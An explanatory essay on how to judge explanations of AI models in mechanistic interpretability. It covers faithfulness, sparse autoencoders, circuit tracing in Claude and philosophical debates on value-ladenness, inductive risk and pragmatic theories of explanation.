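# How to judge explanations of AI models by usefulness and by truth

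## What is an explanation of a model, and what can be asked of it?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why a trained model behaves as it does, shorter and easier to understand than the model's full computation. The interpreter is the person or system that seeks and uses the explanation. A doctor deciding whether to trust one of a model's diagnoses and an engineer looking for the fault behind a hundred bad ones are both interpreters. They can reasonably want different explanations of the same model, which is a large part of why people disagree about what a good explanation is.

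Interpretability is the field that produces such explanations. Researchers in one of its branches, mechanistic interpretability, look for them in the steps a neural network takes between input and output.

### Why knowing every number is not enough

A neural network turns its input into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights, applies some simple functions, and repeats this layer after layer until it reaches an output. Developers write a training procedure that gradually adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce errors, rather than choosing the weights by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only this procedure, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic says the same of its own Claude models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language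 model* (2025).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can read every weight in a neural network, compute the output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly, and change any number midway through the computation. They compare this to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. But this is knowledge of only one of the three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. People know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation but often very little about its algorithm.

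An explanation is supposed to close that gap by answering a "why" question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, connect understanding with compression. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace thousands of recorded positions of an ideal pendulum, and anyone can use them to recover those positions and predict new ones. But compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the document inside it and doesn't help anyone understand the document.

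The gap is still wide. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it may widen as models grow. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, towards work likely to help AI safety within about eighteen months.

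### One prompt, followed through a model

One example can introduce most of the field's vocabulary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence during training, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

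To get from the sentence to the answer, the model computes many numbers, called activations. A pattern in these activations may represent Texas. A property that a model represents in its activations is called a feature. Barez and colleagues set two requirements for a feature. Its pattern must predict when the concept is present, and changing the pattern must change the related behaviour.

Older methods, called input attribution (or feature attribution, where "feature" confusingly means a part of the input), score the parts of the input by their influence on the output, without interpreting the activations. For the Dallas sentence, they might give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". These scores would help someone check that the model had not relied on an irrelevant word, but they would not show how the model reached "Austin", since a memorised answer and a two-step inference could produce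 the same scores.

To find features, researchers have to look inside, and the obvious place to start is the single neuron, one unit of the network. Neurons turned out to be awkward, because many of them respond to things that seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe one that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting around this. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

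$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, each $\phi_i$ is a feature in the dictionary, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. On the word "Dallas", a feature for Texas might be active along with a few others. Researchers would name that feature by reading other texts that activate it.

Researchers now dispute how much they need the dictionary. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases (the password tool is called John the Ripper), so its effect is more coherent than its triggers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, likewise found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons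 are predictable and can be described concisely. One of those colleagues, Cammarata, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and attributes much of the apparent mixing of concepts to older network designs and weak tools. If this work is right, researchers can often read features directly from the neurons.

Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to trace which features drove which others. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, and this is an example. Some shortcut reasoning also ran alongside the two-step route.

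The diagram was only a hypothesis about Claude, because it described a more readable substitute that approximates Claude. To test it, the researchers altered features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. Then they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a parallel sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". These results would be unlikely if the model had just memorised a sentence about Dallas. However, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from the successes.

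### Same outputs, different steps

Suppressing and swapping parts matters because a correct prediction of the output is weak evidence about the steps behind it. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. For explanatory faithfulness, its steps must also match the model's internal steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness for a model $M$, an explanation $E$ and a range of inputs $D$. At each layer $i$, the model computes activations $x_i$, while the explanation implies that they should be $s_i$. $E$ is explanatorily faithful to $M$ over $D$ to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ on those inputs. A good match on one range of inputs does not guarantee a good match on another. The explanation is meant to match what they call the ur-explanation, the ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of its own learned structure.

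An explanation of a model can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Inside the model, the researchers found two parallel paths instead. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, the other determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The school method is behaviourally faithful wherever the model adds correctly, but it is not explanatorily faithful because nothing in the two paths corresponds to the carried 1.

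Goodfire describes a third way to add, used by an addition module inside a different model. The module handles 6 + 8 by working out several remainders at once: 0 on division by 2, 4 on division by 5, 4 on division by 10, and so on. Together the remainders identify the sum. All three procedures agree on every sum they get right, so someone who saw only those answers could not tell them apart. The difference matters when the model gets a sum wrong. An engineer who believed that the model carried the 1 would expect errors in sums with many carries, and would search the network for a step it does not contain. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about safety testing, since two models may behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

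Researchers can disagree about how different two sets of steps must be to count as different algorithms. One example comes from small networks trained in clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Earlier work had found a network that turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On the dial, 8 is 240 degrees and 6 is 180, which add up to 420, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks of similar structure tend to use a qualitatively different procedure, which it named the Pizza algorithm. It also reported that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention (the operation that moves information between positions in the input) can cause a sharp switch from one procedure to the other.

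*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that the solutions are fundamentally different. If the two inputs correspond to angles $u$ and $v$, every possible pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the answer is a point on a circle. The paper argues that both kinds of network approximate the same map from the torus to the circle, which takes each pair of angles to the point at angle $u + v$, and that they differ only in their intermediate representations. Both papers may describe the same networks correctly. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which compares activations layer by layer, an account of the Clock network would still fit a Pizza network badly. Someone who describes the computation more coarsely could fairly say that the two networks do the same thing, and the definition does not specify how coarse a description should be.

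### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Faithfulness concerns how well an explanation fits a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic.

An explanation of a model must be about the network itself, not the larger system around it. A chatbot may search the web or run several models together, and an account of its answer that relies on the search results explains the system.

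An explanation must refer to real entities in the model, a condition Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "ontic". Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. The causes are in the right order, but there is no aether. Interpretability runs the same risk. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may be illusory or have no causal role. This condition is also the hardest to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real, and they argue for its reality indirectly, from the success of the predictions that rely on it.

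The explanation must be causal and go step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps. Citing a correlation (ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks), a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a general law (metals expand when heated) doesn't give the steps either. A causal explanation of why a metal rod lengthens when heated is that its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so makes the rod longer.

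Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it yields predictions a test could prove wrong. The Dallas circuit met this requirement, because if the model had still answered "Austin" after the researchers replaced Texas with California, that would have been evidence against the circuit.

These conditions classify explanations by kind, not by quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that an explanation can fail one of them and still be useful. For instance, reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer is not a study of the network alone, but it may help someone monitor the model.

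### The straightforward explanation

We can always explain a network $f$'s output $y$ on an input $x$ by recording every operation in the computation of $f(x)$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation and note that it amounts to a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. For the Dallas sentence, it would list each multiplication and addition that led to "Austin".

It does extremely well by the standards so far. Its output is correct, and its intermediate values are the model's own, so it matches the model perfectly at every layer. It also seems to meet the four conditions on a plain reading. It concerns only the network, contains only numbers the network computes, leaves no gaps between steps, and would be refuted if a rerun gave a different value.

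A complete record of a model's arithmetic on one input helps almost nobody. A typical network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it processes. Someone who checked one multiplication per second would need more than thirty years to get through a single word. They still wouldn't know what the model does when the input mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, because the record covers only one input. The record does include the step from Dallas to Texas, but that step is spread across many unlabeled numbers.

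Accuracy therefore cannot be the only measure of an explanation's quality, even when it extends to every inner step. A usable explanation has to leave out most of the computation, and accuracy alone doesn't determine what to omit. Brevity isn't a reliable measure either, since the explanation that Claude carries the 1 is short and easy to follow but wrong about what Claude does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their conditions do not settle what makes an explanation good. They leave open what makes one explanation more useful than another, and what makes it more likely to point towards the truth. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), proposes "explanatory virtues", properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true.

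## Why does the best explanation depend on what the interpreter wants to do?

Neither accuracy nor brevity settles what an explanation should leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that it depends on the interpreter. They call explanations value-laden, meaning that the best one depends on what the interpreter wants or cares about. Their argument is spread over several paragraphs, but it comes to this:

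1. An explanation leaves out part of the model's computation, so it matches the model only to some degree of precision.
2. People with different aims need different degrees of precision. Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more than someone who wants to monitor or steer it.
3. More precision is not always better, because a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise.
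4. The best explanation at one degree of precision is often not the best at another.
5. People's aims depend on what they value.
6. Therefore, which explanation is best depends on what the interpreter values.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave premise 4 unstated, but the argument fails without it. If a network added numbers by an exact and very simple procedure, a description of that procedure would be short and perfectly precise, so it would suit everybody. The argument applies only where extra precision makes an explanation longer or harder to use.

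The word "values" also makes the conclusion sound more dramatic than it is. It covers ordinary aims, such as fixing a bug by Friday, as well as moral concerns, such as protecting patients.

### Starting concepts are a separate matter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that explanations are theory-laden, meaning they depend on the concepts and assumptions the interpreter starts with. These can vary independently of what the interpreter wants to do. For example, two engineers who want to fix the same fault may need different explanations because only one of them knows linear algebra.

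Their main example of theory-ladenness is the sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses this tool assumes that the model's activations are a sum of features and that only a few features are active at a time, even though nobody specifies in advance which features it should find.

Some autoencoders require the further assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. A "TopK" autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, and a "JumpReLU" autoencoder drops any feature whose strength is below a threshold. If a medical model relied on a faint signal for a rare disease, these tools might miss it.

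Researchers can't avoid the problem by relying on the data alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that, in general, no method can separate data into its underlying factors without some prior assumption about the data's structure. The dispute over whether to read features from neurons or from a learned dictionary is partly about which assumption to start with.

Some of these assumptions are about the model and can be false. Someone who assumes that a model uses only a few features at once is mistaken if it uses hundreds. A reader's existing concepts also limit what they can follow, but a doctor who has never heard of a vector isn't mistaken about anything. Researchers sometimes adopt an assumption because it makes their results easier to read, and the assumption then serves a goal. So value-ladenness and theory-ladenness overlap in practice, although neither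 implies the other.

### Which behaviour to explain

An interpreter's goals can affect which behaviour they explain, how precise an explanation they want, and how much evidence they require before accepting it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss all three of these effects under the heading of value-ladenness, but their argument supports some better than others.

On their account, mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour over a subset of its possible inputs, and the interpreter has to choose that subset. A doctor may choose one patient's scan, while an engineer may choose all the scans from one machine.

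Hardly anyone disputes that goals affect which problem a researcher chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists four stages at which values might affect science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and spreading or applying the results. Most philosophers think that only the role of values in gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses is contentious. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, the sociologist Max Weber answered the objection that scientists make an evaluation whenever they select a subject. He said his critics had misunderstood his call for neutrality, which concerned how scientists report their findings.

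The doctor and the engineer need different answers because they are asking different questions. If they asked the same question, the same explanation might still be best for both. So the fact that interpreters choose which behaviour to explain makes explanations value-laden only in a weak and uncontroversial sense.

### How much precision to ask for

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that nobody can interpret a network without choosing, at least implicitly, a "scale of precision". Two people each have to make this choice even if they want to explain the same behaviour of the same model.

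Vaintrob illustrates this with two extremes. An n-gram model predicts the next word from statistics about short runs of words, here up to three or four words long. It is crude enough to run on a personal computer, yet it accounts for almost all of the reduction in loss, the usual measure of prediction error, between an untrained network and a large version of the language model Llama. This doesn't show that n-grams explain Llama, because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in quality. Even a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) much smaller than OpenAI's early model GPT-1 has a lower loss than the n-gram model.

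At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to include every accident of training, which is more detail than anyone wants. It would have to cover the effects of errors in the data, the finite sample, the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Many networks can only approximate a smooth curve with joined straight pieces, so it would have to describe those pieces too.

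Vaintrob rejects the idea of avoiding the choice by explaining everything that helps the model perform well. Networks can use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples. Memorising each one reduces the loss a little, but cataloguing them all would be laborious.

An interpreter could explain only what helps the model on new text. This would exclude many memorised examples, but not all. For example, fans may copy a quotation from an obscure story onto a few dozen web pages, some of which end up in the training data and others in the test data. A circuit that memorised the quotation would then help on both, although it is far less general than a circuit for concepts related to Paris. Many circuits fall between these two, and the model's performance doesn't show which of them an explanation should include.

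These examples support premises 3 and 4. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and present the koan as a direct consequence of value-ladenness, but the two claims are not equivalent. One can accept that every explanation needs a stated precision without accepting that the interpreter's goals should set it. Vaintrob looks for a precision that the model itself might determine. Vaintrob proposes making a series of increasingly degraded versions of the model, from the full model to one that gives random outputs, and repeating an experiment on them. If a finding still holds after a lot of degradation, it probably doesn't depend on memorised details.

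In the comments on *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob compares choosing a precision to heating hydrogen until its molecules break into single atoms. This is a good way to study atoms but a terrible way to study molecules. Physics limits the sensible choices, but the physicist still has to decide which to study. Similarly, facts about a network could narrow the range of useful precisions without determining which one to use.

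The accuracy an explanation needs can depend on its use. In an invented example, a hospital has a model that recommends for or against intensive care, and researchers have produced three explanations of its recommendations. The staff could use them in three ways. Crude steering, such as making the model generally more cautious, requires an explanation that matches the model in at least 75% of cases. Monitoring requires 90%, and a guarantee requires 99.5%.

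| Features in the explanation | Cases in which it matches the model | Shortest adequate explanation for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | Crude steering (needs 75%) |
| 50 | 95% | Monitoring (needs 90%) |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | A guarantee (needs 99.5%) |

If $t_g$ is the match that goal $g$ requires, each person is choosing

$$E_g = \arg\min_E \ \text{length}(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{match}(E) \ge t_g$$

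Interpreters choose the shortest explanation that is precise enough for their goal. Each explanation's length and match rate are the same for everyone, and only the required precision, $t_g$, changes with the goal.

The explanation with 5,000 features is precise enough for all three purposes, so the example depends on a preference for short explanations. That preference is reasonable for people because, at one minute per feature, the shortest explanation takes five minutes to read and the longest takes more than 83 hours. A computer program that could use 5,000 features as easily as five would have no reason to choose a shorter explanation.

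Ayonrinde and Jaburi, crediting the researcher Nora Belrose, add that an interpreter has to choose the metric for precision as well as the amount. In the hospital example, a match in 99.9% of cases is an average, and the remaining 0.1% might all be patients with the same rare condition, which would make the average a poor basis for a guarantee.

Changing the metric can even reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose the hospital's model also gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Explanation A reproduces the score exactly for 99 patients in every 100 but is wrong by 50 points for the other one. Explanation B is wrong by 2 points for every patient. A's average error is 0.5 points and B's is 2, but A's largest error is 50 points and B's is 2. A is therefore better for forecasting the model's average score next month, and B is better for guaranteeing that no score will differ from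 the explanation by more than 5 points.

One metric is designed for interpreters who want guarantees. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), the interviewer Daniel Filan says one way to read Gross's project is as a proposal to turn an explanation into a proof about the network, then grade the explanation by how good a bound the proof gives and how short the proof is. An explanation that is excellent for steering could score badly, because a rough account of what usually happens may not help prove a tight bound.

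The argument for value-ladenness succeeds on precision. If precision costs length, and different tasks need different amounts or kinds of precision, then no single explanation will be best for everyone. But this is compatible with firm answers. Once the hospital has chosen a goal, a metric and a required match, anyone can check which explanation is the shortest adequate one, whatever they personally care about. (Whether truth itself is relative to goals is a further question.)

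### How much evidence is enough

The hospital example treated the match rates as known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of tests and must decide when they have tested enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers' intended applications, such as AI safety, strongly influence how much evidence they demand, and for this reason compare interpretability with climate science and public health rather than theoretical physics.

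This challenges the value-free ideal that scientists should minimise the influence of moral, personal, social and political values when they gather evidence and accept theories. Under this ideal, they may still use "cognitive" values, such as accuracy and simplicity. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) makes explicit that they may also choose their topics for non-scientific reasons.

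Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute the ideal to Weber, but the philosopher Heather Douglas writes in *Values in Science* that he did not state its full form, which emerged from a debate in the 1950s. Weber himself demanded that investigators keep the facts they establish separate from their judgement of whether those facts are good or bad. An engineer could meet this demand by reporting that a model uses patients' postcodes and separately saying that this is unfair.

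Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that an ideal has to be at least partly attainable, and that this one seems not to be. But the ideal asks scientists to minimise the influence of certain values, and people can reduce an influence that they can't eliminate. Weber made a similar point about his own demand when he said that a duty nobody can perfectly fulfil is still a duty. A better objection would be that scientists who ignored the consequences of their mistakes would be doing their job badly.

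Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, and because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when it is strong enough. We should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was confident enough.

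Some simple decision theory makes the argument exact. Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that a hypothesis is true. Let $C_a$ be the cost of accepting it when it is false, and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting it when it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is then $(1-p)C_a$, and the expected cost of rejecting is $pC_r$. Accepting is the better choice when

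$$(1-p)\,C_a < p\,C_r$$

Adding $pC_a$ to both sides gives $C_a < p\,(C_a + C_r)$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_r}$$

The threshold for accepting an explanation depends only on how bad wrong acceptance is relative to wrong rejection. If wrong acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Suppose researchers estimate a 0.8 probability that the hospital's model does not rely on the type of scanner as a shortcut. If wrongly accepting this conclusion is nine times as bad for the hospital as wrongly rejecting it, because a wrong acceptance could harm patients, the hospital should not accept it yet. For a researcher who only wants to decide what to study next, the two errors might be equally bad, in which case the researcher should accept it. Both decisions are reasonable, even though they rest on the same evidence.

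Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, instead concluded from such cases that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let the people who use it make their own decisions. Consider the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer of it than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis once and for all could not serve both. Always using the strictest threshold would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

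Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.8, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the weightiest objections to his view. He also conceded that his account bears no resemblance to our ordinary picture of science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for instance, state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

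Douglas has two further answers to Jeffrey. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she points out that people treat scientists as authorities and act on what they say, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors. More importantly, scientists risk error long before they have a final hypothesis to assess, when they choose methods, classify data and decide how to interpret ambiguous results.

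Her main example is a set of studies on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Toxicologists examined slides of the rats' livers and sometimes disagreed about whether the same slide showed a malignant change. Counting doubtful slides as malignant risks a false alarm, while counting them as benign risks missing a real danger. Choosing a threshold for statistical significance involves the same trade-off. These choices affect any later calculation of the probability that dioxin is harmful, but the officials who read the final report can't see them.

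Interpretability researchers make similar choices when they name features, leave weak connections out of their diagrams and set aside prompts on which a method failed. If they report that a circuit is 80% likely to be correct, that figure depends partly on how they handled the doubtful cases.

Douglas's answer is more convincing about science in practice than about ideal science. In principle, the toxicologists could have reported a probability for every slide, as a defender of Jeffrey might say they should have. But a study involves too many small decisions for anyone to do this throughout.

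The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the ideal in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that scientists commit themselves to shared standards of inference, such as a 5% level of statistical significance, when they join the profession. A scientist who follows the standard doesn't need to weigh the ethical consequences of each mistake. But somebody had to choose 5%, and Rudner had already quoted a statistics textbook that said there was nothing sacred about the usual levels.

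Even Douglas, who lets values help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient, says they must not count as evidence themselves. A hospital that has paid a lot for a model may hope the model is safe, but that hope is no reason to believe it is. Critics reply that nobody can reliably tell which role a value played in someone else's reasoning. Douglas suggests watching how scientists respond to new results. If someone's conclusion never changes as the uncertainty shrinks, either they have an extreme view of how bad a mistake would be or they are treating their preferences as evidence.

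None of the six steps in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is about evidence, so it doesn't show that evidential standards depend on values. To show that, they need Rudner's argument, which is convincing about decisions, such as whether to keep using a model, but less convincing about belief, where Jeffrey's reply is still somewhat persuasive. Rudner's argument also doesn't give a badly supported explanation any more support. If one explanation has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2, the first remains more probable however harmful a mistake would be. A cautious hospital might still switch its model off because of the rival explanation, while believing that the rival is probably false.

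## If quality depends on goals, is truth relative too?

If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that an explanation's quality depends on goals, the best explanation for an engineer may be a poor one for a doctor. It would be much more worrying if truth also depended on goals. A company could then say that its medical model doesn't rely on the type of scanner, a hospital could say that it does, and both would be right for their own purposes.

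Philosophers of science argued about a similar problem in the 1980s. The argument began with a theory that makes explanation depend heavily on context.

### What a why-question leaves unsaid

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an extract from his book *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The wording of a question often doesn't settle what someone is asking. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Or they may want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, and then the answer has to give his motives.

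On this theory, context supplies three things that together identify the question:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic, $P_k$, is the fact to explain. The contrast class, $X$, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation, $R$, is the kind of reason the person wants. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want a mechanism ("because the heart pumps it") or a function ("to bring oxygen to every part of the body").

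Someone who gives an answer of the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$" claims that $P_k$ is true, that the other members of $X$ are false, and that $A$ is true. The word "because" adds only the claim that $A$ is a reason of the requested sort. So context affects what is being claimed, but most of the claims are ordinary statements about the world. Context also can't make up for a false premise in the question. If a model answered "Austin", nobody who knows this can properly ask why it answered "Sacramento".

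### One output, two contrasts

Imagine a chatbot that declines every question unless its features for a familiar subject are active. Someone asks it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". Researchers change its activations and record what happens.

| Change to the chatbot | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | "Sacramento" |
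| Suppress the features for a familiar subject | Declines to answer |

The chatbot said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because its Texas features were active and its California features weren't. It said "Austin" rather than declining because its features for a familiar subject were active. The familiarity features were still active when the chatbot said "Sacramento", so they don't explain why it said "Austin" instead. It also answered when it represented the wrong state, so the Texas features don't explain why it didn't decline.

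Both answers are true, and one description of the chatbot could include both. Two researchers who gave these answers would be answering different questions, even if they thought they disagreed. They would have a real disagreement if they gave incompatible answers with the same topic, contrast class and sort of reason in mind.

Van Fraassen also suggests how to compare answers to the same question, though he is less confident here. We can ask how probable an answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Within each department the rates are about the same. If Janet applied to history and was rejected, her choice of department explains this better than her sex does,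 because once we know the department, her sex makes no difference to her chances. That judgement depends on the admission figures, whatever answer we would like.

### Can any truth explain any other?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that the theory lets almost anything count as an explanation, because its formal definition puts no limit on $R$. For example, we can define a relation that holds only between the fact that Saturn has rings and our question about the chatbot. Under the definition, the only possible answer is then that the chatbot said "Austin" because Saturn has rings.

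Their example is the death of President Kennedy. The topic is that he died on 22 November 1963, the alternatives are the other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the planets would count as a relevant answer. If the objection succeeds, anyone can turn a fact of their choice into an explanation by choosing a suitable relation.

In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, Lloyd and Anderson (1993) follow the philosopher Alan Richardson in replying that this objection misreads van Fraassen. Van Fraassen says elsewhere in his book that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it. Astral influence isn't part of accepted science, so we should reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context.

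Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated a restriction of this kind and argued that it would force van Fraassen to accept that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that scientists can find out what is relevant only by consulting their current theories, so a deeper kind of relevance would make no difference to their practice.

This reply explains why we reject astrology, but it makes a good explanation depend on what a community accepts. Lloyd and Anderson imagine asking why one person in a study developed lung cancer, and the answer is that he smoked two packs a day for twenty years. They allow that someone who justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant could reject the question. That person might be reasonable, but the smoking would still have caused the cancer. The reply is also less helpful in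 interpretability than in medicine, because interpretability researchers have no settled theory of which parts of a network are relevant. They disagree about whether to look at neurons or at a learned dictionary.

A better reply is to limit the relevance relation to causes, as Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) do in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They apply this approach to an old example about a fatal carriage accident. A doctor attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen took such cases to show that explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues say that the four are citing different parts of one causal history. If the brake was in fact sound, the carriage-builder's explanation is false for everyone, including other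 carriage-builders.

Researchers can enforce this limit unusually well in a neural network, because they can change a suspected cause and rerun the model. They can't change Saturn's rings, but they know that no step of the computation depends on them. The test can miss a real cause, though, because a network may have two routes to an answer. Removing one may then change nothing, even though the network was using it. Similarly, someone who visits both sunny Rome and a tanning salon would still have a tan if they had skipped one of the two, though both contributed to it.

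### A target fixed by the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine their claim about goals with realism, the view that there is a fact about how the model works, which an explanation can get right or wrong. On their view, the trained model determines what the ur-explanation contains, and an interpreter's goals determine only how much of it they need and how precisely they need it.

Lloyd and Anderson discuss a similar idea from the philosopher Peter Railton, who imagined an "ideal explanatory text" for each fact. Nobody could write the whole text for a carriage accident, but a short answer explains the accident to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about the text. The doctor and the barrister can therefore both give good explanations by telling us about different parts of the text.

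Realism has to allow for rough explanations. The hospital's five-feature explanation matched its model in 80% of cases, so it is false as a claim about every case but true as a claim about roughly 80% of them. It is true even for someone who needs a 99.5% match and has no use for it. Once we specify how precise an explanation is meant to be, we can check it without knowing the reader's goals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their realism with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. It holds that theories which were far from the truth could make so many accurate new predictions only by a miracle. They apply the argument twice:

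1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about new data, so their internal representations probably correspond to things in the world.
2. If an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at each layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, the explanation probably comes close to the ur-explanation.

The first step is the weaker one. A medical model could predict well by recognising which hospital's scanner took each image, without representing much about disease. But an explanation that said so would be true of the model, however little the model had learned about medicine. The second step can therefore survive some failures of the first. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which is a stronger claim.)

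A harder problem is that the ur-explanation is an idealisation. It describes only the structure the model has learned, so someone has to decide what counts as structure. If that decision depends partly on our interests, the ur-explanation does too. A complete record of the model's arithmetic avoids this problem, but hardly anyone can use it.

### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should judge a scientific model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which she distinguishes from how accurately it represents its target. For example, a street map that ignores the curvature of the Earth is adequate for finding a hotel.

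We could judge explanations of AI models in the same way. The school method of addition adequately explains Claude's arithmetic for someone who only wants to predict its correct answers, but not for an engineer who plans to look for the carried 1 inside the model. A realist can accept both judgments and still say that the explanation is false. Saying so is useful because the first person then knows not to rely on the explanation if their purpose changes.

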